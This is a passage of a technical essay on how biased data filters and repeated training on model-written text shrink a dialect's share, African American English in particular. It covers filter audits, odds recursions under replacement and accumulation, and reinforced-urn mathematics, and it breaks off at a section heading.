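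Any temperature below 1 is such a disturbance. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If this applied directly to the choice between two varieties, a temperature of 0.9 would turn a 10% dialect share in the pool into 8.0% in the next batch. Marchi and colleagues prove that for almost every starting mix, a model that fits its data perfectly ends up producing a single option, which in this example would be the standard variety. The human documents remain in the pool, but their share of it shrinks toward zero.

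This result has two weaknesses as a guide to dialects. Developers apply temperature to individual tokens, and how strongly that shifts the choice of variety has to be measured. The theorem also describes an infinite horizon, and the decline could be very slow because the steps shrink as the pool grows. The result still shows that keeping all the human data can fail to preserve a minority, even without a filter. A filter that favours the standard variety would also push the share consistently in one direction.

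The theorem does not conflict with the good TinyStories result at temperature 0.3, because the reported losses stop at the fourth model and average loss is a very poor measure of dialect shares.

### Average loss barely changes when a share falls

Suppose that 10% of real documents are in dialect, and a model gives the dialect only 5%. In all other respects it is unchanged, so once a document has begun in dialect, the model continues it as well as before. The loss on a document is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in units called nats. Every dialect document is now half as probable, so its loss rises by ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. Every standard document is slightly more probable, so its loss falls by ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054. The average change is

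0.1 · ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 · ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021 nats per document.

Researchers usually report loss per token. If a document has 500 tokens, the increase is about 0.00004 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 0.004%. By comparison, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 in the TinyStories experiment changed by 0.08 per token over four models under accumulation, about 2,000 times as much. Even a near-total loss of the dialect has little effect:

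| Share the model gives the dialect (true share 10%) | Extra loss per document | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.00004 |
| 1% | 0.144 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 0.367 | 0.0007 |

The effect is so small because the wrong share raises the model's loss only once per document. The first few words usually reveal the variety, and after that the model predicts the remaining hundreds of tokens as well as it would with the correct share. The effect is even smaller for rarer dialects. If the true share is 0.1%, which is closer to what real corpora contain, a model that halves it has a loss about 0.0000004 nats per token higher.

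A model that trains on less dialect text will probably get worse at predicting it. Suppose its loss on dialect text rises by 0.1 nats per token, which is a substantial decline. If dialect makes up 10% of the tokens, average loss rises by 0.01, which a careful experiment might detect. If dialect makes up 0.1%, average loss rises by only 0.0001, which would be easy to miss among ordinary differences between training runs.

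Almost anything can therefore happen to a dialect while the average loss stays bounded. The experiments are good evidence that models trained on accumulated data keep producing competent text, but they could not have detected a dialect's decline even if the training data had included a dialect.

### Grammar can disappear while text looks richer

Measures of linguistic complexity and diversity, an obvious alternative to loss, can also mislead. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 linguistic features in five models with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them for one pass, making eleven generations including the original.

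In GPT-2, the smallest model, the features moved in opposite directions:

| Feature of GPT-2's output | Change from first to last generation |
|---|---|
| Question marks | −92% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Connectives such as "however" | +126% |

By the usual aggregate measures alone, the text seemed to become richer over the same generations. Sentences had deeper grammatical trees (up 45%) and more embedded clauses (up 33%), words got longer, and vocabulary within each stretch of 100 words became more varied.

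To check whether further training was the cause, Liu trained another GPT-2 on fresh human text in every generation. In that model, no feature changed by more than about 5% per generation, whereas question marks had fallen by about 22% per generation under self-training.

Not all the other models changed in the same way as GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, passives fell by 50%, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses became eight times as common, apparently because the model had started writing forum posts. The fall in questions in GPT-2 may also partly reflect genre, since all 32 prompts were openings of declarative sentences and the output became more like essays. The passive detector found only about a third of passives, though its accuracy was fairly stable across generations.

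Liu attributes the pattern to structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations that a feature requires. Across the five models, depth predicted a feature's decline better than its original frequency did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was not statistically significant. Exclamation marks, which need no grammatical structure, also fell by 99%, which is hard to explain by depth. I would not rely on the theory to predict which dialect features are most at risk, but the measurements do show that a feature's rarity is a poor predictor of its decline.

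This experiment was pure self-training, with no human data kept or added, so it does not test accumulation, and none of its 17 features was a dialect feature. But it shows that particular constructions can collapse while the summary statistics improve. Habitual "be" could decline in the same way, unnoticed unless someone counts it.

### What to measure instead

The most direct measurement is the share of each variety in a model's output. Researchers can sample documents from each round's model with the same neutral prompts and classify them by variety. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* reports that some trained networks retain every category but in the wrong proportions, so checking only whether dialects survive would miss this kind of error.

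Detecting a decline in a rare dialect's share requires large samples and a good classifier. At a 0.1% share, 10,000 documents contain about ten in dialect, give or take three, so a halving would be hard to distinguish from chance. False positives also keep the measured share artificially high. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of standard documents and a dialect with a 0.1% share disappears completely, the measured share falls only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

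Comparing the rate of each dialect feature with its rate in human dialect text is a useful check on the classifier. A model can drop habitual "be" and overuse "ain't" while still writing documents that the classifier labels as African American English, and this comparison would reveal both changes.

Loss measured only on dialect text shows whether a model can still predict the dialect. It should be measured on a fixed set of human-written documents and reported with the loss on comparable standard text, but it cannot replace the first measurement. Halving the dialect's share adds only 0.693 nats to the loss on each dialect document, or about 0.0014 nats per token for a 500-token document, so a model could continue to predict the dialect well while hardly ever producing it.

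## How filters reject dialect text more often

Accumulating data does not restore a dialect's share once it has changed, so with a filter in the loop, the dialect's future share depends heavily on how biased the filter is. Researchers have tested many of the filters that developers use, mostly on African American English. Only some of the results can be converted into a relative pass rate, which is needed to calculate a dialect's future share.

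### The relative pass rate

A filter's pass rate for a type of document is the fraction of those documents it keeps. The relative pass rate, r, is the dialect pass rate divided by the standard-variety pass rate. In the 1,000-document example, the filter keeps 60% of dialect documents and 80% of standard ones, so r = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The filter is biased against the dialect when r is below 1 and favours it when r is above 1.

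The effect on the share is simplest in terms of odds, the number of dialect documents per standard document. A share p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 100/900, or 0.111. Filtering multiplies the 100 by one pass rate and the 900 by the other, which gives

new odds = r × old odds,

or, written as a share,

p′ = r·p / (r·p + 1 − p).

With r = 0.8, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.0889, and the share falls from 10% to 0.0889/1.0889 = 8.2%. A rare dialect's share shrinks by almost exactly the factor r, so 0.1% becomes 0.08%.

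A filter's effect on a given dialect share depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. A filter that keeps 6% of dialect and 8% of standard documents discards far more text than the one in the example but changes the share by the same amount. If a pipeline applies several filters in sequence, their relative pass rates multiply, provided each rate is measured on the text that the earlier filters let through. Two filters with r = 0.8 act like one with r = 0.64 and reduce a 10% dialect share to 6.6%.

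### Sixteen filters on the same web text

The broadest test of filters on dialect text is *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a very large pool of lightly filtered web text. They selected equal numbers of African American English and White-aligned English documents, counting a document only if an automatic classifier rated it at least 80% likely to belong to its group. Because the filters use different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from that filter's average. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the African American English documents than the White-aligned ones.

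Two features of the test weaken this result. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor developed the classifier on tweets (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016), and it does badly on the web pages it rates most likely to be dialect. When native speakers checked its labels on C4, a widely used web corpus, they found identifiable dialect features in 45% of texts rated 50–60% likely to be dialect, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, much of the "dialect" set was text that a quality filter should reject. The dialect documents were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters give short documents lower scores.

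Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts than the other two sources, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Genre affects the scores, but this test cannot measure bias because it had no matching standard text. Transcripts are scarce online, so their higher scores do little to help the dialect.

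The corpora themselves contain more dialect where filtering is lighter:

| Corpus | Documents classified as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
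| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora also differ in their sources, so filtering does not explain every gap. The two versions of C4 are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether a word list was used to filter them.

### Language identification

A developer building an English corpus usually starts by removing text in other languages. A language-identification tool uses each document's words and short letter sequences to estimate the probability that it is in English, and the developer discards documents below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports cutoffs of 0.50 for Meta's first LLaMA models, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4, though C4 used a different tool from the other two. Dialect spellings and constructions can lower the estimate, and a higher cutoff then rejects more dialect text.

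Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) report in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that standard tools mislabelled African Americans' tweets as non-English more often than white users' tweets. Tweets are short and give a tool little evidence, so the disparity may be smaller for full web pages.

Lucy and colleagues compared how filters treat web pages by the place and type of author, not by dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to infer who ran each site and where, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One language-identification tool, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained names that led the tools to misclassify them.

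A ratio of removal rates can make a bias look larger than its effect on a dialect's share of the text. The CLD2 cutoff removed only about 5% of all pages. If it removed 5% of Northern European pages and 12% of Eastern Asian pages, the ratio of their retention rates, r, would be 0.88/0.95 = 0.93. However, Lucy and colleagues had already excluded pages that another tool rated less than 50% likely to be English, so their data probably lacks the worst cases.

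*CHALIS* (2026) reports that one of the most frequent errors in web corpora is mistaking a less common language for a more prominent relative, as can happen with Slovak and Czech. In the Somali corpus described in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), language identification labelled none of the 1,077,804 documents as Maay Maay, a variety spoken in southern Somalia. *SomaliWeb v1* gives three possible causes: people mostly speak Maay Maay and seldom write it online, earlier filters may have removed it, and the tool may fail to recognise it in news-style text. Nobody knows how much Maay Maay there was before filtering, so r cannot be calculated.

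### Similarity to reference text

Many quality filters measure how closely a document resembles text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, for example, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights in a document and converts the total into a probability that the document is "high quality".

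Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher, or where home values were twice as high. Together, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

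Topic and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Dialect writing online is often short and conversational, so it would probably score low on style even if the classifier had no weights for dialect words. But Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, and they report average scores instead of pass rates, so their results give no value for r.

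Contrary to the general pattern, two of the classifiers that Deas and colleagues tested did not disfavour the dialect documents, even though both used Wikipedia as reference text. Topic could be the reason. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that scored highest on a Wikipedia classifier, 21% of pages on music and 25% of those on film passed. If the "dialect" documents in RedPajama-v2 were full of artists' names and lyrics, their subject may have raised their scores more than their grammar lowered them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

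Some quality filters use simple rules instead of a reference text. Google DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model check a document's length, its repetition and symbols, and whether it contains common words such as "the" and "with". Lucy and colleagues found that these rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and that most other filters also favoured individuals. They had expected such filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, because colloquial writing might score lower. Colloquial writing is therefore not always at a disadvantage, at least compared with pages of product listings.

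### Perplexity

Perplexity filters also use a reference text, but they measure how predictable a document is. The developer trains a small language model, often on Wikipedia, and discards documents that have high perplexity under that model. One common pipeline, CCNet, ranks documents by perplexity and keeps the third or two thirds with the lowest perplexity.

Dialect text tends to have higher perplexity even when its content is the same. On Yang's paired reasoning problems, the loss of the nine base models was on average 0.56 nats per token higher for the dialect version, which makes perplexity e^0.56 = 1.75 times as high. Across models, the gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, or a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. These models were trained on a much wider range of text than Wikipedia, so a small model trained on Wikipedia might show an even larger gap. But Yang did not test a filter, and r would also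 depend on the cutoff and on how much perplexity varies among ordinary documents.

A similar gap exists within a single dialect. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports that language models assign lower probability to sentences with features of a less prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic than to equivalent sentences in the prestigious one. A perplexity filter could therefore keep the total amount of Egyptian Arabic fairly stable while shifting it towards the prestigious variety.

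### Toxicity classifiers and word lists

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as offensive or harmless, so it can learn their prejudices. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that both classifiers and human labellers were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. In the test by Deas and colleagues, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus was among the 13 filters that gave dialect documents lower scores.

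Word lists are a cruder kind of filter. C4's creators removed every document that contained any word from a list written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues measured the effect in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), using the dialect classifier trained on tweets to assign each document to its most likely variety. The list removed 42% of African American English documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2% of White-aligned ones.

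Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 documents rejected by the list into topic groups and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list also contains a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence, and it matches the word regardless of who is writing or why.

The list also changes which kind of dialect remains. Deas and colleagues compared 17 grammatical features in C4 with and without the list and found that all of them became rarer with it. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most frequent of these features before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

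A newer audit also suggests that these filters remove much that people would keep, although it studied mentions of social groups, not dialect. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged, but there were only two annotators, and their 500-sentence sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The audit also reports how often each filter flagged mentions of different groups, but only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so those rates cannot be converted into pass rates.

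### Scoring by a language model

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the quality of text. To save money, they often have a large model rate a sample of documents, typically from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a small classifier on those ratings to score the rest. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from such classifiers. A dialect text could therefore score lower than a standard one with the same educational content.

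FineWeb-Edu was made by applying an educational classifier to FineWeb, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how large this effect might be. African American English made up about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. By the odds rule, r is the ratio of the odds after filtering to the odds before, which for such small shares is nearly the ratio of the shares, 0.0009/0.03 = 0.03. A dialect document was about one thirtieth as likely as a standard one to pass the filter. However, the FineWeb figure comes from a sample, and many documents labelled as dialect may have been lists of artists and search terms, which have little educational value in any variety. For real dialect writing, r could be much closer to 1.

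Reward models learn from human preferences to predict which of two responses people would choose, and developers use them to steer a model's training or select among its outputs. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and responses in standard English and on versions translated into African American English by rule-based software. All 17 scored the standard responses higher, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in dialect, all 17 scored a standard reply higher than a dialect one.

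Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem posed in either standard or African American English. Eight models had a statistically significant dialect bias, but its direction varied by task. On average, answers scored higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Yang changed only the dialect of the problem, while Mire and colleagues also changed the dialect of the response. The response matters more for a training loop because it is the text a developer would keep or discard.

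### From removal rates to r

The published figures that allow a calculation give a wide range of values:

| Filter and source | Documents compared | Calculation | r | A 10% share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list, Dodge and colleagues | African American vs White-aligned English | 0.58/0.938 | 0.62 | 6.4% |
| C4 word list, Dodge and colleagues | Hispanic-aligned vs White-aligned English | 0.68/0.938 | 0.72 | 7.5% |
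| C4 word list, Deas and colleagues | African American English vs all documents | 0.628/0.924 | 0.68 | 7.0% |
| Gopher rules, Lucy and colleagues | Pages from Eastern Asia vs Northern Europe | 0.69/0.74 | 0.93 | 9.4% |
| Gopher rules, Lucy and colleagues | Individuals' vs organisations' pages | 0.741/0.717 | 1.03 | 10.3% |

The third row uses document counts. C4 has 280,604 dialect documents with the word-list filter and 447,032 without it, while the whole corpus has 365 million documents with the filter and 395 million without it. The last two rows show how much a common set of rules can favour one group of authors over another, but they do not compare dialects.

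For real dialect writing, the word list's r may be lower than the value in the table. Among documents labelled as dialect, the native speakers found real African American English more often in those the list removed than in those it kept. But a word list is one of the harshest filters for this dialect, so 0.6 to 0.7 is not typical of filters in general. The 0.8 in the odds example is a plausible middle value, not a measured average.

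Most other results are average scores, which cannot be converted without knowing the cutoff. Suppose that standard documents' scores follow a bell curve, and dialect documents' scores follow the same curve shifted down by 0.3 standard deviations. The same shift then gives very different values of r:

| Standard documents kept | Dialect documents kept | r |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
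| 35% | 24.7% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

A small bias in scores therefore does more damage under a strict filter. Strict filters are in current use. For example, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the top 50% of documents by educational score in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next.

### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web text contains a lot of boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech, and nobody seriously proposes training on all of it. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic model, says that its quality filter discards some useful text but describes the net effect as strongly positive because the filter removes far more noise. C4's word list also had some of its intended effect, since the native speakers recruited by Deas and colleagues found inappropriate or stereotyping text more often in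 the version without the list.

Filters meant to improve a model can also make it perform worse. Toxicity filtering makes models produce less unsafe text but lowers their benchmark scores, according to work by Longpre and colleagues that Stranisci and colleagues cite. Lucy and colleagues cite a finding by Gao that discarding too much text with a quality filter can worsen performance on later tasks. Developers can notice and correct for these losses, but they are less likely to notice a loss of dialect because the usual benchmarks contain almost no dialect text.

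Keeping non-standard text in training data need not make a model worse at standard language. *BERnaT* (2025) compares Basque language models trained only on standard text, such as news and Wikipedia, with models also trained on social media and historical writing. The additional text improved results on non-standard Basque without lowering them on standard tasks. These models analyse text rather than generate it, so the result may not apply to large generative models.

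Filters also leave behind a poor sample of the dialect. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a person. Others were from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The raters considered 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% stereotyping, though they agreed no better than chance on which ones were stereotyping.

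Developers usually filter the human text before the first round, so accumulation preserves a dialect share that is already reduced and a sample that already misrepresents how people write. A loop that starts from C4 would have a p0 of 0.07%, down from 0.11% before the word-list filter.

### Whether machine-written dialect passes more easily

Nearly all these pass rates come from human text, but in later rounds of a training loop the filter mostly processes model-written text, so the same r may not apply. A model that exaggerates a dialect could use more of the words on a toxicity list than real speakers do. If it instead adds only a few dialect features to otherwise standard prose, its text could pass more often than theirs.

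Mire and colleagues provide the closest evidence that the source of the text matters. All 17 reward models gave lower scores to dialect text that rule-based software produced. On pairs that people wrote, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. But most of the human pairs were tweets, which the researchers scored without a prompt, and they think this change of setting partly explains the difference in results. The software also applied fixed rules rather than writing freely as a language model would.

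A direct test would run dialect and standard documents, some written by people and some by a model, through the same filter at its normal cutoff. The documents would cover the same topics and be of similar length. This would give one value of r for human text and another for synthetic text. If a filter easily passes mild synthetic dialect, the measured share of dialect text could stay steady while the features that distinguish the dialect become rarer in that text.

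## What happens to the share when each round's filtered text is added

Given r, we can calculate how a dialect's share changes over many rounds. The calculation assumes that each model writes the dialect exactly as often as it appears in the training set, and that r is below 1 and the same in every round. It also assumes that the filter checks documents only when they enter the pool, that no new human text arrives, and that the corpus is large enough for random variation to be negligible.

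Under these assumptions, the dialect's share tends to zero whether the developer replaces the old data or keeps it, but it declines much more slowly if the developer keeps it. With r = 0.8, a 10% share halves in fewer than four rounds under replacement and in about 56 rounds under accumulation. These figures and the other dialect shares below are calculated from an assumed r, not measured in trained models.

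### Replacement

Under replacement, every round multiplies the dialect's odds by r again, because the next model reproduces the mix of the filtered text. After t rounds,

odds after t rounds = rᵗ × starting odds.

With r = 0.8, ten rounds multiply the starting odds of 0.111 by 0.107, which gives odds of 0.0119 and a share of 1.2%. After twenty rounds the share is 0.13%, or about one document in 1,000.

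### Accumulation

Suppose every round adds as many documents as the human corpus contained. The developer then has to generate extra text to replace what the filter rejects. If the filter keeps 80% of standard documents and 64% of dialect ones, the first model must generate about 1,280 documents for 1,000 to pass.

Count the human corpus as the first batch, and let pₙ be the dialect share of a pool of n batches. The next model writes the dialect with share pₙ, and by the odds rule the filter reduces this to

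qₙ = r·pₙ / (r·pₙ + 1 − pₙ).

The new batch joins n older ones, so the share of the enlarged pool is

pₙ₊₁ = (n·pₙ + qₙ) / (n + 1).

Starting from 10% with r = 0.8, the first filtered batch has a dialect share of 8.16%. The pool's share becomes the average of 10% and 8.16%, which is 9.08%. The second model writes 9.08% dialect, the filter cuts this to 7.40%, and the pool of three batches ends up at (2 × 9.08 + 7.40)/3 = 8.52%. Repeating this gives the following shares:

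| Rounds | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 0.13% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 5.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.9% |

When the share is small, qₙ is very nearly r·pₙ, and the recursion simplifies to

pₙ₊₁ ≈ pₙ · (n + r)/(n + 1) = pₙ · (1 − (1 − r)/(n + 1)).

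With r = 0.8, the first filtered batch cuts a small share by 10% of its value, the tenth by 1.8% and the hundredth by 0.2%. The cuts get smaller because each batch is a smaller part of the pool. But they all go in the same direction, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit. It grows like the logarithm of n, so the product of all the factors falls roughly as

n^−(1−r).

The steps in the regression argument were also proportional to 1/n, but they were random and partly cancelled, so the error stayed bounded. The steps from a filter with a constant bias do not cancel, much like those in kernel density estimation with a fixed bump width.

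The human documents stay in the pool, but after 100 rounds they are one of 101 batches. Dialect still makes up 10% of that batch. That accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of the pool's 4.5% dialect share, and models wrote the rest.

A rarer dialect loses almost the same proportion of its share. With r = 0.8, a dialect that starts at 0.1% falls to about 0.066% after ten rounds of accumulation and 0.043% after a hundred. Under replacement, it would fall to 0.011% after ten rounds.

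How fast the share falls under accumulation depends heavily on r. At r = 0.5, a 10% share falls to 3.5% after ten rounds and 1.2% after a hundred. At r = 0.95, the share is still about 8% after a hundred rounds. When the filter is mild, someone who sees only the first few rounds could easily mistake this slow decline for a stable share.

Subsampled accumulation follows the same recursion on average, with some extra chance variation that is larger for smaller samples.

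The assumption that models reproduce their training mix probably overstates the dialect's share. If a model writes the dialect at half the odds in its training set, and the filter then multiplies the odds by 0.8, the combined factor is 0.4. The formulas still apply with 0.4 in place of r.

### The pool's growth matters more than the number of rounds

In the formula n^−(1−r), n measures the size of the pool in units of the human corpus. The number of rounds matters only because each round makes the pool larger. If the pool grows G-fold, a small share is multiplied by about G^−(1−r), so it halves when the pool has grown by a factor of

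2^(1/(1−r)).

| r | Pool growth that halves the share | Part of the share left after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 1,000,000-fold | 71% |
| 0.9 | 1,024-fold | 50% |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | 25% |
| 0.7 | 10-fold | 13% |
| 0.62 | 6-fold | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 3% |

The row for 0.62 uses the value for C4's word list and African American English, which comes from human text.

The rule is an approximation for small shares and small batches. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a family of growth processes that includes this one and gives a formula that also covers large shares. In the notation used here, the quantity

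p / (1 − p)^r

falls in proportion to the pool's size raised to the power −(1 − r). For a small p, the denominator is close to 1, and the pool-size rule follows. At 10% the decline is somewhat slower than the rule predicts. It takes about 40-fold growth to halve a 10% share at r = 0.8, and more like 57-fold when the batches are as large as the human corpus.

When every batch is the same size, the decline seems to stall. The pool takes 31 rounds to grow 32-fold and almost a thousand more to grow 32-fold again, so the share in the table falls by more than two percentage points in the first five rounds but by only 1.6 points between rounds 100 and 1,000.

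The slowdown disappears if the batches grow along with the pool. Suppose the pool doubles every round, so each new batch is as large as everything before it. The new share is then the average of the old share and the filtered one. This multiplies a small share by (1 + r)/2 every round, or 0.9 when r = 0.8, so the decline is exponential again. Starting from 10%, the exact recursion gives 3.7% after ten rounds, compared with 6.8% for equal batches.

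After ten doublings, the pool is 1,024 times the size of the human corpus and the share is 3.7%. Equal batches would take 1,023 rounds to reach that size and would leave a share of 2.9%. The share is lower because the bias has more chances to compound over many small batches. In a very large batch, one model writes all the documents before any of them can influence a later model.

If the new batches are much larger than the pool, keeping the old data hardly helps. A batch nine times the size of the existing pool multiplies a dialect's small share by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, compared with 0.80 under replacement. A developer's promise to keep all the human data is therefore little evidence that dialects will keep their share, unless one also knows how much synthetic text the developer adds.

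By one estimate, 30% of the internet was generated content as of 2025. If all of that text had passed a filter with r = 0.8 in a single round, a small dialect's share would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% of what it had been. This example is rough because the web is not one pool with one filter, but it suggests that a moderate bias has not yet reduced the share much through accumulation alone. The share's mathematical limit is zero, but even a million-fold increase in the pool would leave about 6% of the original share at r = 0.8, so the limit may be irrelevant to any corpus that anyone could build.

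### Urns with unequal reinforcement

The recursion describes only an average. To include chance, one can add a filter to Pólya's urn, so that a drawn ball adds another of its colour only if the filter accepts it. The filter accepts a dialect ball with probability 64% and a standard ball with probability 80%.

Mathematicians call this a randomly reinforced urn. It is used in clinical trials, where each colour stands for a treatment and a patient's good response adds more balls of that treatment's colour. As the trial continues, the urn assigns more and more patients to the better treatment. *Asymptotic Properties of a Multicolored Random Reinforced Urn Model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main results. If one colour has a larger average reinforcement than the other, its share of the urn converges to 1 with probability one.

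The starting mix does not affect this limit. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives conditions for a version of the theorem, and the only one on the starting mix is that the urn contains at least one ball of the favoured colour. So even a dialect that made up 90% of the human text would eventually lose out, although it would take longer.

Without a filter, the limiting share was random but almost never zero. With a constant filter bias, it is zero with probability one. Chance still affects how much of the dialect is left at any given time, especially if there were few dialect documents at the start.

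The number of dialect documents keeps growing, however. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) proves that the number of balls of the weaker colour, divided by the r-th power of the number of balls of the stronger colour, converges to a positive random number. Here r is the ratio of the two average reinforcements, 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. The number of standard documents eventually grows in proportion to n, so the number of dialect documents grows as n^r. Dividing by n shows that their share falls as n^−(1−r), in agreement with the recursion.

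Results for more than two colours cover a corpus with several dialects. Only the colours with the highest average reinforcement keep a positive share between them, and every other colour's share goes to zero. Yang and colleagues prove this for urns in which someone draws several balls at a time, which is closer to a loop that adds text in batches. Their theorem requires every drawn ball to add at least one new ball. It would fit a pipeline that adds three copies of each dialect document and four of each standard one, but it does not strictly cover rejected documents. An older multicolour theorem that they review, for single draws, does allow a draw to add nothing.

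The dialects' shares also change relative to each other. If one dialect has r = 0.8 and another has r = 0.6, their counts grow as n^0.8 and n^0.6. When the pool has grown 1,000-fold, the ratio of the second dialect to the first has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. A filter can therefore reduce the variety among dialects before any of them becomes negligible.

The same mathematics appears in quite different settings. Franchini derives the formula for qₙ for a growing computer memory whose filter admits erroneous and correct items at different rates, and also applies it to Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing. In that model, the police choose where to patrol in proportion to the incidents they have already recorded in each of two areas, and only a patrol that finds something adds a record. If patrols are always slightly less likely to find incidents in one area,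 its share of the records tends to zero, although the police never stop recording incidents there.

### A falling share and a growing number of documents

In the example with r = 0.8, the number of dialect documents rises in every round of accumulation while their share falls:

| Rounds | Documents in the pool | Dialect documents | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 11,000 | about 750 | 6.8% |
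| 100 | 101,000 | about 4,500 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | about 29,000 | 2.9% |

Every round adds some dialect documents and removes none, so their count rises, but their share falls because the rest of the pool grows faster. When a large pool doubles, a small dialect's count grows by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Under replacement, the count itself falls from 100 to about 12 after ten rounds and to about one after twenty.

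The share is the relevant figure for a model's own writing, because a model that reproduces its training mix writes the dialect 4.5% of the time after 100 rounds, however many dialect documents it has seen. Its output also feeds the next round.

A model's ability to understand a dialect may depend more on the number of dialect documents than on their share. Training on the whole pool includes every dialect document, however much standard text is added. If the number does matter more, the outcome for speakers would be much better than the shares alone suggest.

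After 100 rounds, the pool holds 4,500 dialect documents, but people wrote only the 100 that were there from the start. The rest are imitations by successive models, and in the regression argument, synthetic data added no information beyond what the first real batch contained. If the models overuse "ain't" or leave out habitual "be", thousands of their documents could teach later models a distorted version of the dialect.

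The second reason is that the growing number of dialect documents in the pool helps only if the training set grows too, and developers cannot enlarge it forever. Under subsampled accumulation, with a fixed sample of 1,000 documents, the number of dialect documents in the sample falls with the share, from 100 to about 68 after ten rounds and 45 after a hundred. By then an average sample contains only one of the original human dialect documents. The rest are still in the pool, but most models never train on them.

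An experiment could measure how far comprehension depends on the count, the share or the number of human examples. It could hold one of them fixed, vary the others, and test each model on the same human dialect text.

### Selection can undo the benefit of accumulation

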